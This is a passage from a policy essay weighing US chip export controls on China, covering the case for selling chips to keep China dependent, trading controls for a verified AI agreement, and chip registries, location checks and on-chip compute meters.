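Controls therefore probably do shorten the time they stay effective, but by less for lithography than for simpler tools. This matters most if powerful AI arrives late. Suppose China would keep buying foreign chips until 2040 without controls, but would make its own by 2036 with controls. If powerful AI arrived in 2038, China would have plenty of chips either way, but suppliers could cut it off only if they hadn't imposed controls early.

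### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Some opponents of the controls would rather keep China buying American chips. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* makes the best case for this. The controls protected Huawei from foreign competition, and Huawei used the growing demand to expand its research and production. Chinese companies that used to prefer American chips increasingly design products for domestic ones. If Nvidia could sell freely, Huawei would have fewer customers, and China would have more to lose from a later ban.

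Sales to China also help pay for American research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that a complete break with China would cost US firms about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year. Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion, while firms in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion. Most of the lost business would therefore go to US allies rather than Huawei, unless the allies also stopped selling to China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* also favours investment in new technology over controls, arguing that controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run.

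For dependence to help with AI safety, the United States would have to cut China off well before powerful AI arrived. Suppose the two countries had equal compute until the ban, after which US compute doubled every year and China's didn't grow. The US would have ten times as much compute as China after 3.3 years. To reach that lead in time, the ban would have to start around September 2026 if powerful AI arrived at the end of 2029, but could wait until 2037 if it arrived at the end of 2040. The dependence argument is therefore much stronger if powerful AI is far away, provided that a future government recognises when to act and is willing to do so.

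If powerful AI is close, selling chips could quickly erase most of the US lead. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that without chip exports the United States would gain 21–49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. With unrestricted H200 exports, it might gain only 1.2 times as much. If these ratios applied to the two countries' total compute and *g* × *a* were 7.5, the US lead would fall from 18–23 months to about one month. Critics quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* also warn that American companies might be financing a Chinese AI industry meant to replace them.

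Beijing may not let its companies become dependent on American chips anyway, as its refusal of most H200 deliveries suggests. CSIS cites a forecast that domestic chips will make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Selling China more American chips can slow Huawei down only if Chinese companies are free to buy them.

The argument is weaker still for chipmaking machines, which would keep working long after a ban.

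### Trading denial for an agreement

The United States and its allies could also offer to relax the controls if China accepted limits on dangerous AI and let inspectors verify compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that gave verified assurances could buy the best AI chips. Only the few countries that help make these chips would need to participate actively. The agreement would affect little ordinary trade, since the best AI chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips. Belfield argues that China should find this less hostile than the present controls because it would offer a way out of them.

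Chatham House argued in April 2026 that export controls aren't the best bargaining chip. Smuggling and more efficient algorithms weaken them, and a country's success with AI depends increasingly on how widely people use it. It recommends adding limits on training compute, restrictions on how people can use the most capable models, and checks on who can access them through the cloud.

If the controls are losing their value, that is a reason to trade them soon rather than keep them out of negotiations. Chatham House raises a bigger problem, which is that Washington keeps changing its policy. China has little reason to let inspectors in if the next president could bring the controls back, or if this one might relax them in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue. Washington also can't grant all of the relief on its own, since ASML would need Dutch permission to sell EUV machines to China.

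Denial could also spoil later cooperation. Chinese leaders who think the controls are meant to hold their country back may doubt that the United States wants inspections for the sake of safety. China has already filed a complaint about the controls at the World Trade Organization. Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *Strategic Stalemates* that ordinary commercial chips don't qualify for the security exception in trade law.

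The United States could have avoided this distrust by offering China an agreement first and imposing controls only if it refused. It is too late for that, and lifting the controls now without a deal would give away leverage without making a deal clearly more likely. But the United States could still state publicly what China would have to do to have the controls lifted. Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions were shorter when the conditions for lifting them were clear. This gives the idea some support, although clear conditions may be more common in disputes that are easier to settle.

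China has less to gain from a deal as it gets closer to making its own chips. Suppose it will be able to make all it needs by the start of 2035, and the supplier coalition has a 10% chance of collapsing each year until then. At the start of 2027, a deal that ended the controls would spare China an expected 5.1 years or so of denial. By the start of 2031, there is a one-in-three chance that the coalition would already have collapsed, and if it hadn't, a deal would spare China only about 3.1 years.

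Access to chips may become more valuable as AI improves, which is a reason to wait before trading away the controls. If each year of access were worth twice as much as the year before, ending the controls would be worth about 40% more to China in 2031 than in 2027, provided the coalition had survived. But after allowing for the chance of collapse, the expected value would be about 9% lower in 2031 than in 2027. Waiting would also leave less time to set up inspections before powerful AI arrived.

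The suppliers could negotiate early but relax the controls in stages. They could start by selling chips for use in monitored data centres, because they could stop deliveries if China broke the agreement. They should sell chipmaking machines last, if at all, since China could keep using them even if the deal collapsed.

### What denial can leave behind

Governments could use the denial period to make later agreements easier to enforce, even if they reach none in that time. As long as only a few firms make advanced AI chips, a few governments can require checks in nearly all of those chips. According to Chatham House, the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make companies verify that their AI chips stay in authorised locations.

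Some of these checks could be ready soon. Ansari thinks a chip registry and software that estimates a chip's location need more engineering but no fundamental research. Chips that count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit are much further away. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype.

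Ansari cites an estimate that chips with such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks governments could lose the ability to require these features by about 2032, or by 2036 if things go well, as more countries build advanced fabs and developers learn to train models across many sites. If the ability is lost by about 2032, even the fastest programme would finish slightly too late.

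The meters wouldn't have to be tamper-proof. A government with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find. A back door added during manufacturing would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run.

Buyers might also refuse chips that the US government could switch off. Ansari describes a proposal under which a majority of a group of governments would have to approve some training runs, so no single country would have control.

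If powerful AI arrives in 2029, probably only the registry and location checks will be ready. By 2040, most of the world's AI chips could have meters, but chips from Chinese fabs would have them only if China had agreed. China has more reason to agree while it still needs foreign chips.
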